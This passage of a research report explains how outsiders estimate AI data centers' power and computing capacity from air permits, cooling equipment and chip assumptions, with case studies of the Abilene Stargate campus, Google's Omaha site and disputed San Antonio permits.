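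Business Insider's formula implies that data centers with Virginia's 26 GW of generators use 6.6 to 10.5 GW on average. Blackwell puts the industry's load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, at about 90 percent. Applied to PJM's figure for peak demand, that gives an average of roughly 4.5 GW in 2025. The formula therefore overestimates use by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.3, and Amazon's objection looks sound for statewide totals. The comparison is rough because the generator count and the electricity figures don't cover exactly the same sites or dates.

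The same formula would underestimate average use at a data center that has filled up. It would put Sequoia's average at 30 to 49 MW, but Sequoia would average 87 MW if it reached its maximum load and had a 90 percent load factor. Halving the maximum makes little sense for a busy data center, where demand barely changes from hour to hour. It works better as a crude allowance for empty space across many sites. Facility power, without the halving, is a better basis for estimating how much computing one site could do.

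### Cooling as a second source

A calculation that starts from generators can greatly underestimate the largest AI data centers, the opposite of the problem with Virginia's. Backup power at these AI data centers may fall well short of peak load, because an operator that can let some of its chips stop during an outage needs fewer generators.

Cooling is harder to economize on, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Modern AI data centers produce so much of it that their cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or around the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the units and calculates:

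IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting. Cooling capacity is therefore somewhat higher than IT power, but still lower than facility power. For example, a site with 110 MW of cooling and an overhead of 1.1 would have 100 MW of IT power and, at a peak PUE of 1.2, 120 MW of facility power.

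The capacity of each cooling unit is difficult to estimate. Epoch AI compiled the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found how capacity varies with the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. Counting the fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. The analyst also has to identify the type of equipment correctly. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin uses air-cooled condensers. When Epoch AI treated them as cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method does not work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

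A permit for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, allowed Epoch AI to check its model. Air permits may cover cooling towers because the fine droplets that escape from them leave particles of dissolved minerals in the air. The Omaha document gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. Converting this to cooling capacity takes two standard industry figures:

144,480 gallons a minute ÷ 3 gallons a minute per cooling tower ton = 48,160 tons

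48,160 tons × 4,396 watts per ton = 212 MW

From above, Epoch AI could see seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model estimated 210.5 MW from these, less than 1 percent below the permit's figure. A cooling tower ton is a quarter larger than the ton engineers use for ordinary refrigeration, so using the smaller ton would give only 169 MW.

The close agreement shows that fan counts can give a good estimate of cooling capacity, at least for these towers, but it doesn't establish how much IT equipment the building has. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) rates the site's three operating buildings at 237 MW of IT power, or 79 MW each, which is well under half of the 210.5 MW. Cooling overhead is far too small to explain the difference, since even with an overhead of 1.2, the towers could support 175 MW of IT power. Google may have installed spare towers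 or left room for denser equipment, but we can't determine that from the fans or the water flow.

Epoch AI's stated error range is wider than the Omaha result might suggest. Based on product specifications, real cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI found almost no error in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as an IT power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that value. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it partly on the same reference data.

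Epoch AI concluded that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so an estimate of 100 MW usually means a true value between 71 and 140 MW. That range is wide for one site, but narrower than the disagreement over how much load a given generator capacity implies. Maximum load was about 80 percent of generator capacity at the Californian diesel sites, while peak demand across Virginia was about 19 percent of permitted capacity.

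Since cooling estimates don't depend on backup power, an analyst can use them to catch a misleading generator count. Epoch AI compares as many sources as it can find, and it compared six for the power capacity of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

### From power to chips

When a company discloses how many chips a site has, Epoch AI can reverse the calculation and estimate IT power from the chip count. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip and adds 14 percent for other IT equipment. Epoch AI trusts this estimate more than the one based on cooling, but can rarely make it.

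More often, Epoch AI knows the power and has to infer the type and number of chips. It starts with estimates of which chips the owner has bought, and assumes they go into use about three months after the sale. For example, it assumes that a Google data center that opened in early 2026 uses a mix of two generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and that a Microsoft site that opened in spring 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. It then divides IT power by the power needed per chip to get the number of chips.

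To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance. Its figures for Omaha show how much the choice of chip matters:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity added (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
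| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 | 401,000 |

All five buildings have the same estimated power, but the third adds nearly three times as much computing capacity as the first, and Epoch AI expects the fifth to add ten times as much. It expects the last two to be built mainly because Google has cleared enough land for them. A 40 percent error in the power estimate would matter less than assuming the wrong chip generation. A company can also replace old chips with newer ones in an existing building, and it may have no reason to change the generators or cooling towers if the load stays within the same electrical and cooling limits.

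The user is also hard to identify from permits and images. Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips at Omaha, but lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, only as a speculative user. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent computing capacity from cloud providers, and the parties often keep the arrangements for particular data centers secret. A building permitted in a cloud provider's name could therefore serve one AI company or thousands of ordinary business customers.

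The workload is just as hard to determine from this equipment, because training a new model, answering users' questions and storing company records all require power and cooling. Epoch AI bases its performance measure on 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most training of leading models uses, so the measure suits training better than other work. The measure is also a theoretical maximum from the manufacturer's data sheet, so it would be the same if the chips were idle.

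## What do permits for on-site gas turbines show about an AI campus?

A gas turbine permit can be a badly misleading guide to a data center campus's size, though it may look more reliable than a list of emergency diesel generators because it often describes a power plant large enough to run whole buildings. A campus may use turbines as its main supply, as backup, or only until its grid connection is ready. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the first turbine permit covered less than a third of the campus's likely peak demand, and a later application would bring the total to about one and a half times that demand.

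The developer Crusoe built the campus. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. State files list the site as the Longhorn Data Center, so a search for "Stargate" or "OpenAI" may miss those files.

### What a turbine application lists

On January 23, 2025, a consultant working for Crusoe applied for the site's operating permit. The application went to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's air regulator. The file, TCEQ (2025), lists this equipment:

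| Equipment | Number | Capacity of each (MW) | Total (MW) | Running time for each (hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 350 gas turbines | 5 | 38 | 190 | 8,760 |
| GE LM2500 gas turbines | 5 | 34.1 | 170.5 | 8,760 |
| Caterpillar diesel generators | 12 | 2 to 3 | 28.5 | Up to 300 |
| Caterpillar diesel generators | 6 | 2 or 3 | 15 | Up to 100 |

The turbines burn pipeline gas. Each has a selective catalytic reduction system, which adds ammonia to the exhaust so that a catalyst can break down the NOx.

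Several of these details hint at how the owner means to use the plant, most obviously the running time. The consultant expected the turbines to run for all 8,760 hours of the year and the diesel generators for no more than 300. But an applicant has good reason to ask for unlimited hours even if it expects to use far fewer, because a cap would limit how long it could run the turbines later.

The catalysts also suggest long running hours. TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit*, a later draft for the site, gives a federal limit of 1.2 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour for the Titan turbines. At that rate, all ten turbines running all year would emit about 1,900 tons, far above the 250-ton threshold for a major permit in areas with clean air. They would stay below 250 tons if they ran for less than about 1,150 hours a year. A developer that wanted only backup power could therefore have accepted a cap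 on hours instead of buying catalysts, unless the state's own conditions required catalysts.

The type of turbine is a weaker hint about how often the plant will run. These are simple-cycle turbines, which release their hot exhaust, while combined-cycle plants use it to make steam and generate more electricity. Simple-cycle turbines therefore burn more fuel for the same amount of electricity, and normally suit a plant that runs only occasionally. But a developer in a hurry may buy them for its main supply because it can get them sooner. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that buyers of combined-cycle turbines faced waits of up to seven years, and that Crusoe chose GE turbines derived from jet engines instead.

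The application also includes a diagram of the power supply, which has lines from both the turbines and the grid to "Data Center 1 & 2". A layout drawing shows that the GE turbines feed building 1 and the Solar turbines feed building 2. The campus now has eight buildings, so the turbines' total capacity doesn't represent the power needs of the whole campus.

Drawings can also differ from the equipment list. This drawing labels six turbines of each make, although the application covers five, and marks space for a future battery and diesel tank. An outsider should treat such items as options the designers wanted to keep open, and check satellite images for the equipment.

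### Abilene's permits in date order

Abilene's air permits carry different numbers and, in some cases, different company names:

| Number | Type | Applicant or holder | What it covers | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177262 | Permit by rule | Abilene DC 1, later a campus association | 18 diesel generators, later 62 | In the January 2025 application; press reports date it to 2024 |
| 177263 | Standard permit | Same | 10 turbines, 360.5 MW | January 22, 2025, in the draft operating permit; press reports date it to 2024 |
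| O4721 | Operating permit | Same | The turbines and diesel generators above | Application January 23, 2025; draft probably from August 2025 or later |
| 182126 | Major permit | Crusoe Energy Systems | 41 more turbines and 18 more generators | Application in 2025; pending in July 2026 |
| 182267 | Change to permit 177263 | Campus association | Diesel as a second fuel for the five GE turbines | Pending application |

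A standard permit, like the permit by rule, is a minor Texas permit with conditions set in advance. This one covers equipment that generates electricity. The site still needed a federal operating permit because the consultant calculated that its emissions of NOx and two other pollutants could each exceed the threshold of 100 tons a year.

Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* describes the 2024 minor permits as covering ten turbines and 62 diesel generators. The state files suggest that the generator count grew later. The January 2025 application lists only 18 generators, totaling 43.5 MW, while the draft operating permit lists 62, totaling 169.9 MW, under the same permit-by-rule number. Someone who looked up that number only in January would have missed about three quarters of the diesel capacity.

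The draft is undated, but it names the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, which became the owner on June 24, 2025. Meszaros (2025) sent TCEQ the paperwork for this change, *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, in August, so the draft probably dates from then or later. The association's contacts used Crusoe email addresses, although the form lists the new owner as unaffiliated with the old one. All these documents share the site's registration number, RN112029061.

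### Did Texas approve the plant in six days?

Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that Crusoe applied for the 360 MW plant five months before Stargate's public announcement and that Texas approved it six days later. The announcement was in January 2025, so the application would date from about August 2024.

Two documents in the state files offer some support for that month. Crusoe's air-quality consultant dated a map of the site July 30, 2024, and an engineer released the turbine layout "for the purpose of permitting" on September 13. Neither document is an application, but Crusoe was clearly preparing its paperwork by then.

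Other dates don't fit as well. The draft operating permit dates the turbine authorization to January 22, 2025, and Cleanview's profile of the project, *Stargate Abilene*, puts the air-permit application in the same month. Texas may have approved an early version in 2024 and a revised one in January 2025. The application in Cleanview's profile may also be the one for the operating permit, dated January 23, the day after the turbine authorization.

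Texas can approve permits for on-site gas power quickly. Misae Gas Power applied on December 23, 2025, to install 206 gas generators, with a total capacity of 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio. TCEQ granted the permit 22 days later, on January 14, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026). An application for the Abilene turbines was probably filed in 2024, and a fast approval is plausible, but the six-day approval time remains unconfirmed.

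The difference affects how early a permit could have revealed the campus. If the August date is right, the turbine application preceded the Stargate announcement by months. If the first state record dates from late January 2025, it came just after the announcement, when the buildings, under construction since the summer of 2024, were already visible in satellite images.

### The application for 41 more turbines

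In 2025 Crusoe applied for a major permit to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* describes the project as additional generation for "onsite consumption in data center buildings". It lists emissions of seven types of pollutant but doesn't give the number of turbines or their capacity.

Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*, a profile from a nonprofit that tracks power plants, takes the capacity from the application. It lists 1,398 MW for the new turbines, or 34.1 MW each, the same as the GE turbines already on site. It also lists 190.9 MW of new diesel capacity, which looks wrong for 18 generators. Each would have to produce 10.6 MW, more than three times as much as any diesel generator in the draft operating permit. If 190.9 MW is the total for all 80 generators, old and new, the 18 new ones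 would add 21 MW, or about 1.2 MW each.

An outsider could not have reliably estimated the turbines' capacity from the pollution figures. The summary lists proposed NOx emissions of 760 tons a year. If the turbines ran all year at the federal limit of 1.2 pounds per megawatt-hour, that tonnage would imply about 145 MW, roughly a tenth of the capacity in the application. The estimate is too low mostly because the catalysts would keep emissions below that limit.

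Greenhouse gases are a better basis for this calculation because the catalysts do not remove carbon dioxide. Floodlight puts the permitted greenhouse gas emissions of Abilene's existing turbines and diesel generators at more than 1.6 million tons a year, or about 4,400 tons per megawatt of turbines. Oil and Gas Watch gives a figure of over 7 million tons for a proposed Texas plant with 1,543 MW of gas engines, or about 4,500 tons per megawatt. Dividing a similar plant's greenhouse gas limit by about 4,500 therefore gives an estimate of its capacity in megawatts. This method assumes that the applicant calculated emissions for year-round operation, and it would underestimate the capacity of a more efficient plant.

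The major permit was still pending in July 2026, and Global Energy Monitor lists the new turbines as pre-construction, with a planned start in 2027. Crusoe's orders suggest that it is serious about at least part of the expansion. Cleanview reports that Crusoe ordered ten GE turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. Five of those 29 are already in Abilene. Crusoe has not said where the other 24 will go, and they would not be enough for the 41 turbines in the permit application. Crusoe may also buy turbines of another make, since Global Energy Monitor lists a second model for the expansion.

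Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that all of this equipment should have been in one permit. If Crusoe had applied that way, the first application would have given outsiders a much better idea of the developer's plans.

### How the permits compare with the campus

Epoch AI had six sources for the campus's power capacity, some of them direct reports and others based on its models of cooling equipment and AI chips. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. Eight buildings would therefore need 1,176 MW, or about 1.2 GW.

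Company statements about IT power fit this estimate. Crusoe reported 103 MW for each building. On September 10, 2026, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, to its customer. That is also 103 MW per building. Dividing 147 MW by 103 MW gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for most companies.

Each group of equipment in the permits would give a very different answer:

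| Equipment in the permits | Capacity (MW) | Share of the campus's estimated 1,176 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 18 diesel generators in the January 2025 application | 43.5 | 4% |
| 62 diesel generators in the draft operating permit | 169.9 | 14% |
| First 10 turbines | 360.5 | 31% |
| 41 turbines in the pending application | 1,398 | 119% |
| All 51 turbines | 1,758.5 | 150% |

The diesel generators are the worst guide to the campus's load. At the Californian sites in the previous section, the maximum load was about 80 percent of diesel capacity, but in Abilene the estimated load is almost seven times diesel capacity. Together, the 62 generators and the first ten turbines could supply only 45 percent of the campus's peak load.

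The first ten turbines are much more informative when matched with the two buildings on the drawing. Building 1 has 170.5 MW of turbines and building 2 has 190 MW, an average of 180 MW. That is 23 percent above Epoch AI's estimate for each building, but within the range of its six sources. If one turbine in each group of five is a spare, the other four would supply 136 MW to building 1 and 152 MW to building 2, an average of 144 MW, which is within 2 percent of the estimate. The application does not state that any turbines are spares, so the match could be a coincidence.

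The first application alone therefore supported an estimate for only two buildings. An outsider who knew from another source that the campus would have eight could have made a good estimate of its finished capacity by multiplying 144 MW per building by eight, which gives 1,152 MW.

The 51 turbines have a total capacity of 1,758.5 MW, which is more than the 1,520 MW implied for the eight buildings by the highest of Epoch AI's sources. If one turbine in five is a spare, the rest provide about 1,407 MW, still 20 percent above the 1,176 MW estimate. But the new turbines may not all be for these eight buildings. EnergyCapital HTX reports plans for a 900 MW data center next to the 1.2 GW campus. In March 2026 OpenAI canceled plans to expand its partnership with Crusoe in Abilene, and Microsoft later took up the capacity, according to Cleanview. If the turbines serve both sites, their total capacity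 would be less than the sites' combined 2.1 GW.

Permits also can't show how much of the campus is running. By September 26, 2025, satellite images showed five turbines in place and five under construction, and Epoch AI judged that only one building was fully operational. It estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 1, 2026, with 824 MW of IT power. It extrapolated the dates for the last two buildings from the pace of earlier ones because Oracle had given no date.

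### Main power or backup?

Crusoe told Floodlight that the turbines are only for backup, but most of the wording in its filings suggests regular use. The operating-permit application lists the turbines as running all year and separately labels the emergency diesel generators as backup power. The ownership papers describe the site's main business as "Electricity generation for data center". These filings don't contradict Crusoe outright, because a permit for continuous use also allows occasional use.

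The application to burn diesel fits Crusoe's account better. According to TCEQ's plain-language summary, each of the five GE turbines could burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year and pipeline gas for the rest. Diesel stored on site could fuel the turbines if the gas supply failed, and the draft operating permit includes a tank for 40,000 barrels. But a reserve fuel would also be useful if the plant were the main power supply, so the diesel option does not settle the question.

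The grid connection is stronger evidence. Epoch AI identified two substations at the campus, one of 200 MW and a newer one of 1 GW. Together they can supply about 1.2 GW, almost exactly what the eight buildings need. Crusoe has said the data center draws mainly on the Texas grid. With the larger substation complete, the campus probably has little need for the turbines in normal operation.

The situation may have been different at first. Epoch AI considers the older substation sufficient for the first two buildings, but it also estimates that each building would draw 147 MW at peak, or 294 MW together. If the substation could deliver only 200 MW, the turbines would have had to supply the other 94 MW whenever both buildings ran at full power. Cleanview suggests that the turbines might begin as a main supply for training AI models, which can tolerate more interruptions than serving users, and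 become backup once the full grid connection was ready. That sequence would be consistent with both the filings and Crusoe's statement, but it is Cleanview's inference, and Crusoe has not confirmed it.

The estimate of the campus's capacity depends on what the turbines are for. The campus can use about 1.2 GW at once if the first ten turbines back up the grid supply, but closer to 1.56 GW if they run alongside it. Anyone who adds turbine capacity to substation capacity without checking the turbines' purpose may count the same load twice.

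### When a power supplier holds the permit

The developer of a data center may leave the power plant to another company, which then applies for the air permit in its own name. This has happened in Shackelford County, near the Abilene campus. Cleanview reports that Vantage Data Centers, another OpenAI partner, ordered more than 670 gas piston engines for the second Stargate site there. Each has a capacity of less than 4 MW, and together they total 2.58 GW.

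The county's engines also appear in an application from VoltaGrid, a power supplier. TCEQ's plain-language summary of application 182467 describes a plant called the ABI-1 Electric Generating Facility, whose engines will supply "a nearby data center". The data center is probably Vantage's, but a search for Vantage, OpenAI or Stargate could easily miss a plant under VoltaGrid's name. The plant also has an Abilene address, although it is in Shackelford County and the Abilene campus is in Taylor County. Someone searching for gas plants in Abilene could mistake it for another expansion of Crusoe's site.

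The supplier's capacity is also a poor substitute for the customer's demand. One supplier may build a plant in stages under several permits, or serve more than one customer. It may also install many spare engines, because a data center's only power plant has to keep running while some engines are out for maintenance. The 2.58 GW of engines on order is therefore an upper limit on what those engines could supply to the site, not an estimate of what its computers will use. VoltaGrid's application may cover only part of that order.

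Some applications withhold the customer's name. The 1,543 MW plant that Oil and Gas Watch describes belongs to a supplier called ERock, which applied to install 3,428 small gas engines to serve an unnamed "third party". Oil and Gas Watch suggests the customer may be a data center. ERock plans to supply the customer until the grid connection is ready, then provide backup and sell electricity to the grid when demand is high. The engines would therefore go from main power to backup, and the permit would not have to change.

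A researcher can link a supplier's plant to a data center by comparing the plant's coordinates with nearby construction, looking for a shared gas line or substation, and searching the data center's own permits for backup generators.

### What appears once the turbines run

Operating records could show whether the Abilene turbines are really backup. According to Virginia's figures, the eight turbines at VA2, the Vantage data center in Sterling, ran for 68 percent of the hours available to them in 2025, as a main power supply would. If Abilene's turbines ran for only 1 or 2 percent of the year, that would strongly support Crusoe's statement.

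The first records to look for are startup notices and stack tests, which measure the pollution in a turbine's exhaust while it runs. The draft operating permit applies federal rules that require owners to tell regulators when a turbine starts up. For the Titan turbines, it also requires NOx tests and reports of the results, and the application indicates that Crusoe planned to test every year. A test report confirms that a particular turbine exists and works, but it can't establish how often the turbine runs, because backup turbines need testing too.

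The draft also requires the owner to follow Texas's rules on annual emissions inventories. A researcher who has both the inventory and a stack test can divide the year's NOx by the hourly rate in the test to roughly estimate full-load hours. For example, if the tested rate is 5 pounds an hour and the inventory lists 2 tons for that turbine, the turbine ran for the equivalent of about 800 hours at full load. Startups would distort this result, because catalysts remove little NOx until they are hot.

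The EPA's hourly data on output and emissions would be better still, but it probably doesn't include the Abilene turbines. Many large power plants report this data under the Acid Rain Program and related rules, which generally cover generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale. Each Abilene turbine is large enough, but according to the draft operating permit, the turbines do not sell electricity to a utility. Crusoe's representative also answered "no" on the ownership form when asked whether the permit includes requirements from the Acid Rain Program or the related cross-state pollution rule. Plants made up of small engines, such as ERock's, would probably be missing even if they sold power to the grid, because each engine is far below 25 MW.

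More detailed records may exist but not be easy to get. The draft requires the owner to keep enough records, such as hours of operation and performance tests, to prove that it is complying with its permits. The owner must keep monitoring records for five years and make them available to regulators, but they are to be held at Crusoe's office in Denver, not in a public file.

Outsiders can also watch the plant directly. In late March 2026, Floodlight took thermal images that showed one of the ten turbines running. It could have been supplying the campus or undergoing a routine test, and one visit isn't enough to tell which. Repeated images over several weeks would give a better idea of how often the turbines run and how many run at once. Even then, exhaust heat would not show how much of the electricity went to the servers.

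## Why do very large sites hold permits meant for small sources?

The Clean Air Act separates major from minor sources by tons of pollution a year, so a developer can keep hundreds of megawatts of generators on minor permits if the generators' calculated emissions stay low enough. The developer can cap running hours, add exhaust controls or apply for the equipment in stages. In San Antonio, Texas, Vantage Data Centers and its power supplier VoltaGrid hold four minor permits for two campuses with a combined 869 MW of diesel generators and gas engines. Environmental groups sued the companies over those permits in September 2026.

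### Fitting 86 generators under 100 tons

Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a nonprofit that brings pollution cases, listed the equipment in a legal notice it sent to the companies two months before the suit:

| Campus | Permit holder | Equipment | Total capacity (MW) | NOx limit (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omicron Drive | Vantage | 86 diesel generators | 259 | 99.8 |
| Omicron Drive | VoltaGrid | 80 gas engines | 265 | 49.97 |
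| Rogers Road | Vantage | 65 diesel generators | 196 | 99.5 |
| Rogers Road | VoltaGrid | 36 gas engines | 149 | 38.72 |

The diesel generators can stay below 100 tons only if they run very little. The groups behind the notice calculate that the 86 generators at Omicron Drive would emit about 2,018 tons in 876 hours, which they believe is the most Texas's permit by rule allows each generator to run in a year. At that rate, the generators would reach 99.8 tons after only 43 hours at full load. In 500 hours, the figure the EPA usually uses, they would still emit about 1,150 tons.

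A cap on hours is less useful for the gas engines, because they are meant to be the campuses' main power supply. The groups calculate that the 80 engines at Omicron Drive could emit 1,430 tons of NOx a year without restrictions. VoltaGrid's limit is 49.97 tons, 60 pounds below the area's current threshold of 50 tons. To run all year within that limit, the engines would need controls that remove more than 96 percent of the NOx.

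Limits like these keep a source minor only if regulators can enforce them in practice. An inspector can check a cap on hours by reading a meter, but checking a cap in tons requires knowing how much each engine emitted. The groups say the San Antonio permits set limits in tons without requiring the controls, operating limits or monitoring that would make them enforceable. They argue that the limits therefore don't count, and put Omicron Drive's potential to emit at 3,447 tons of NOx a year. In June 2026 VoltaGrid asked Texas to add operating limits and some larger engines to its Omicron Drive permit, but the groups consider the proposed limits too weak.

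### The pattern across Texas

In July 2026 Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, published an analysis of Texas data centers that had received minor permits for on-site power or backup generators since 2024. It found at least 38 data centers with a total of more than 2,100 diesel generators, which may emit nearly 2,500 tons of NOx a year. More than half of the data centers had given emissions estimates just below a threshold that would trigger public input and a more detailed review.

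Floodlight doesn't give the generators' capacity, but at 2.5 to 3 MW each they would total roughly 5 to 6 GW. Their permitted NOx averages about 1.2 tons per generator. Within that limit, a generator like those at Omicron Drive could run about 44 hours a year at full load, so the San Antonio figures look typical for the state.

Many estimates fall just below a threshold, so applicants probably often start with the tonnage they need and calculate the running hours from it. This is legal in itself, provided the limits are enforceable.

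Floodlight's main example is Vantage's 99.8 tons, which it compares with a 100-ton threshold. That threshold applied in February 2024, when Vantage received its first permit for Omicron Drive. But in July 2024, the EPA moved San Antonio into a worse ozone category, which lowered the threshold to 50 tons. Vantage added 64 of the 86 generators in May 2025. The groups expect the companies to argue that the 100-ton threshold still applies because construction began in December 2023.

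TCEQ, the Texas regulator, did not answer Floodlight's specific questions but said it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee who now works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, doubts that the agency can enforce its permits. She says it resolved only 39 of more than 1,400 pending enforcement cases in the past year. TCEQ attributes its low number of enforcement actions to high compliance and says it conducted more than 100,000 investigations in 2025.

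### Filing in stages

A developer can also avoid a major permit by dividing a project. EPA explains that when a minor source expands, the expansion is also minor unless it would reach the major threshold by itself. The hypothetical site in the first section had 44 generators that could emit 440 tons a year, above the 250-ton threshold for an area with clean air. If its owner applied for 22 generators and later for 22 more, each application would cover 220 tons. Unless the regulator treated the two applications as one project, the owner could build all 44 generators on minor permits and keep the usual 500 hours.

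Floodlight found several data centers that had obtained minor permits before seeking much larger expansions, a strategy critics call "small first, big later". At the Abilene campus, for example, Crusoe got permits for ten turbines and then applied for 41 more.

The San Antonio permits also grew. In February 2024 they covered 22 diesel generators at Omicron Drive and 33 at Rogers Road. By July 2025 they covered 86 at Omicron Drive and 65 at Rogers Road, and by November VoltaGrid had permits for 116 gas engines. Someone who found only the first two permits would have counted about 166 MW of generators, little more than a third of the eventual diesel capacity, and would have missed the gas engines.

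The site looks even smaller in the state's building registration. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists a two-story data center at Omicron Drive with four 8 MW data halls, or 32 MW in all. The 86 generators have eight times that capacity, so they almost certainly serve more than this one building.

A major permit application would have given outsiders much more information, including air modeling files, and a chance to comment before construction. If the agency had also required a single application for the whole project, that application would have shown the planned final size.

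The groups say the public had no chance to comment on any of the four minor permits. Hearings came later, when the campuses needed federal operating permits. Rogers Road had its hearing in May 2026. TCEQ's notice for the other campus, *2026-08-17 Vantage Data Centers TX11, LLC* (2026), is dated two years and eight months after construction began there.

A developer that files a series of growing applications may have changed its plans rather than concealed them. By the groups' own account, Vantage first intended to connect both San Antonio campuses to the grid and turned to VoltaGrid after learning that it couldn't. Its 2024 applications may have described everything it expected to build at the time. But James Doty, who spent nearly 30 years monitoring air quality at TCEQ, told Floodlight he doubts that the Abilene expansion was a last-minute decision.

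### Which equipment counts together?

The EPA's aggregation policies are meant to stop developers from splitting a project to avoid a major permit, by having regulators evaluate the whole project even if the company files several applications. Bruce Buckheit, the former EPA enforcement chief, told Floodlight that a company can't apply for two turbines and then, three months later, for two more. Floodlight reports that the EPA's handbooks call minor permits that precede major ones "sham permits". That label seems fair if the developer planned the larger project from the start, but less so if its plans changed.

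Equipment that belongs to different companies can also count as one source, under the test of location, industrial grouping and common control that came up in Covington, Georgia. This test could decide the San Antonio case. Vantage's and VoltaGrid's own NOx limits add up to 149.77 tons for Omicron Drive and 138.22 tons for Rogers Road. Both totals exceed even the old 100-ton threshold, so each campus would need a major permit if its equipment counts as one source, whether or not the groups are right about the higher emissions.

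The location test is easy to apply because each gas plant stands beside the data center it supplies. The groups argue that the plants and data centers also count as the same industry, citing a 1980 EPA rule that classifies a support facility with the business it supports. They say the gas plants have no other customers. Common control is harder to establish because separate companies hold the permits. The groups point to a partnership that Vantage and VoltaGrid announced to deploy more than a gigawatt of generation. The companies' best defense may be that a customer and its supplier can work closely without either controlling the other's equipment.

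Inside Climate News' *Environmental Groups Contest Texas Data Centers’ Air Pollution* quotes two lawyers with no role in the case who doubted that the companies could split the projects. Wayne D'Angelo, who co-chairs a law firm's environmental practice, said companies can't treat generators at one facility separately to stay below the threshold. David Spence, a law professor at the University of Texas, said the data centers would probably be major sources unless their power plants ran very little. A Vantage spokesman said the company had worked closely with regulators and was committed to complying with the law. VoltaGrid did not respond.

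The groups sued on September 21, according to Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas* reports that they accuse the companies of exploiting fast-track permits reserved for minor polluters. In their July notice, the groups said they would seek a court order and civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If they win and the companies have to apply for major permits, outsiders would get a much fuller description of both campuses, though only after much of the construction is done.

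The July notice also accuses Vantage of using the Rogers Road diesel generators as its main power supply in 2025, before the gas plant there was ready. Vantage reported about 22 tons of NOx from the site that year, which is weak evidence by itself because all 65 generators would emit that much in only about 13 hours at full load. That is about the same number of hours as at VA2 in Virginia, where the diesels are backup. The groups have a stronger argument in that Vantage's representative described the data center as operational, while VoltaGrid told TCEQ that its gas plant had not been running in 2025.

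Rives reports that on August 28, 2026, North Carolina approved two separate permits for a single $10 billion data center, although opponents had argued, as they did in Covington, that the equipment belonged under one major permit.

### EPA's proposal to end the notice requirement

The EPA's July 2026 proposal would let each state decide whether to continue to advertise proposed minor permits, make their files available and take comments on them. Major permits and federal operating permits would still require public notice and comment.

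The EPA's main argument is legal. The Clean Air Act requires states to regulate minor construction "as necessary" to meet air quality standards, but it doesn't mention public comment on minor permits. It does give the public a right to comment on permits for major sources in clean-air areas. The EPA says the current rule dates from 1973, four years before Congress created the separate program for major sources, and was never updated to reflect that change.

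The other argument is about workload. State and local agencies told the EPA that they handle large numbers of minor permit applications, many of which have little effect on the air and attract few useful comments. Some said that advertising all of them could draw attention away from the important ones. Many agencies didn't offer a 30-day comment period on every minor permit, and were surprised that the EPA thought they had to.

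The American Petroleum Institute and South Carolina's environmental agency support the change. The agency told the EPA that a blanket federal requirement was neither lawful nor appropriate. Whit Swift, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), expects permitting to be much faster in states that cut back on public participation.

Former EPA staff argue in detail against the proposal in Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation* (2026). They point out that the EPA revised the public-notice rules in 1986 and 2016 and kept the basic requirement both times. In 1986 it also warned that many minor sources together could significantly affect air quality.

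They also dispute the EPA's account of what the states wanted. According to the proposal, "most" air agencies thought their existing practices were well suited to local needs, but in the EPA's own summary of the meetings, only "some" or "multiple" agencies held such views. Public Citizen objects that the EPA has not published the data behind its claims.

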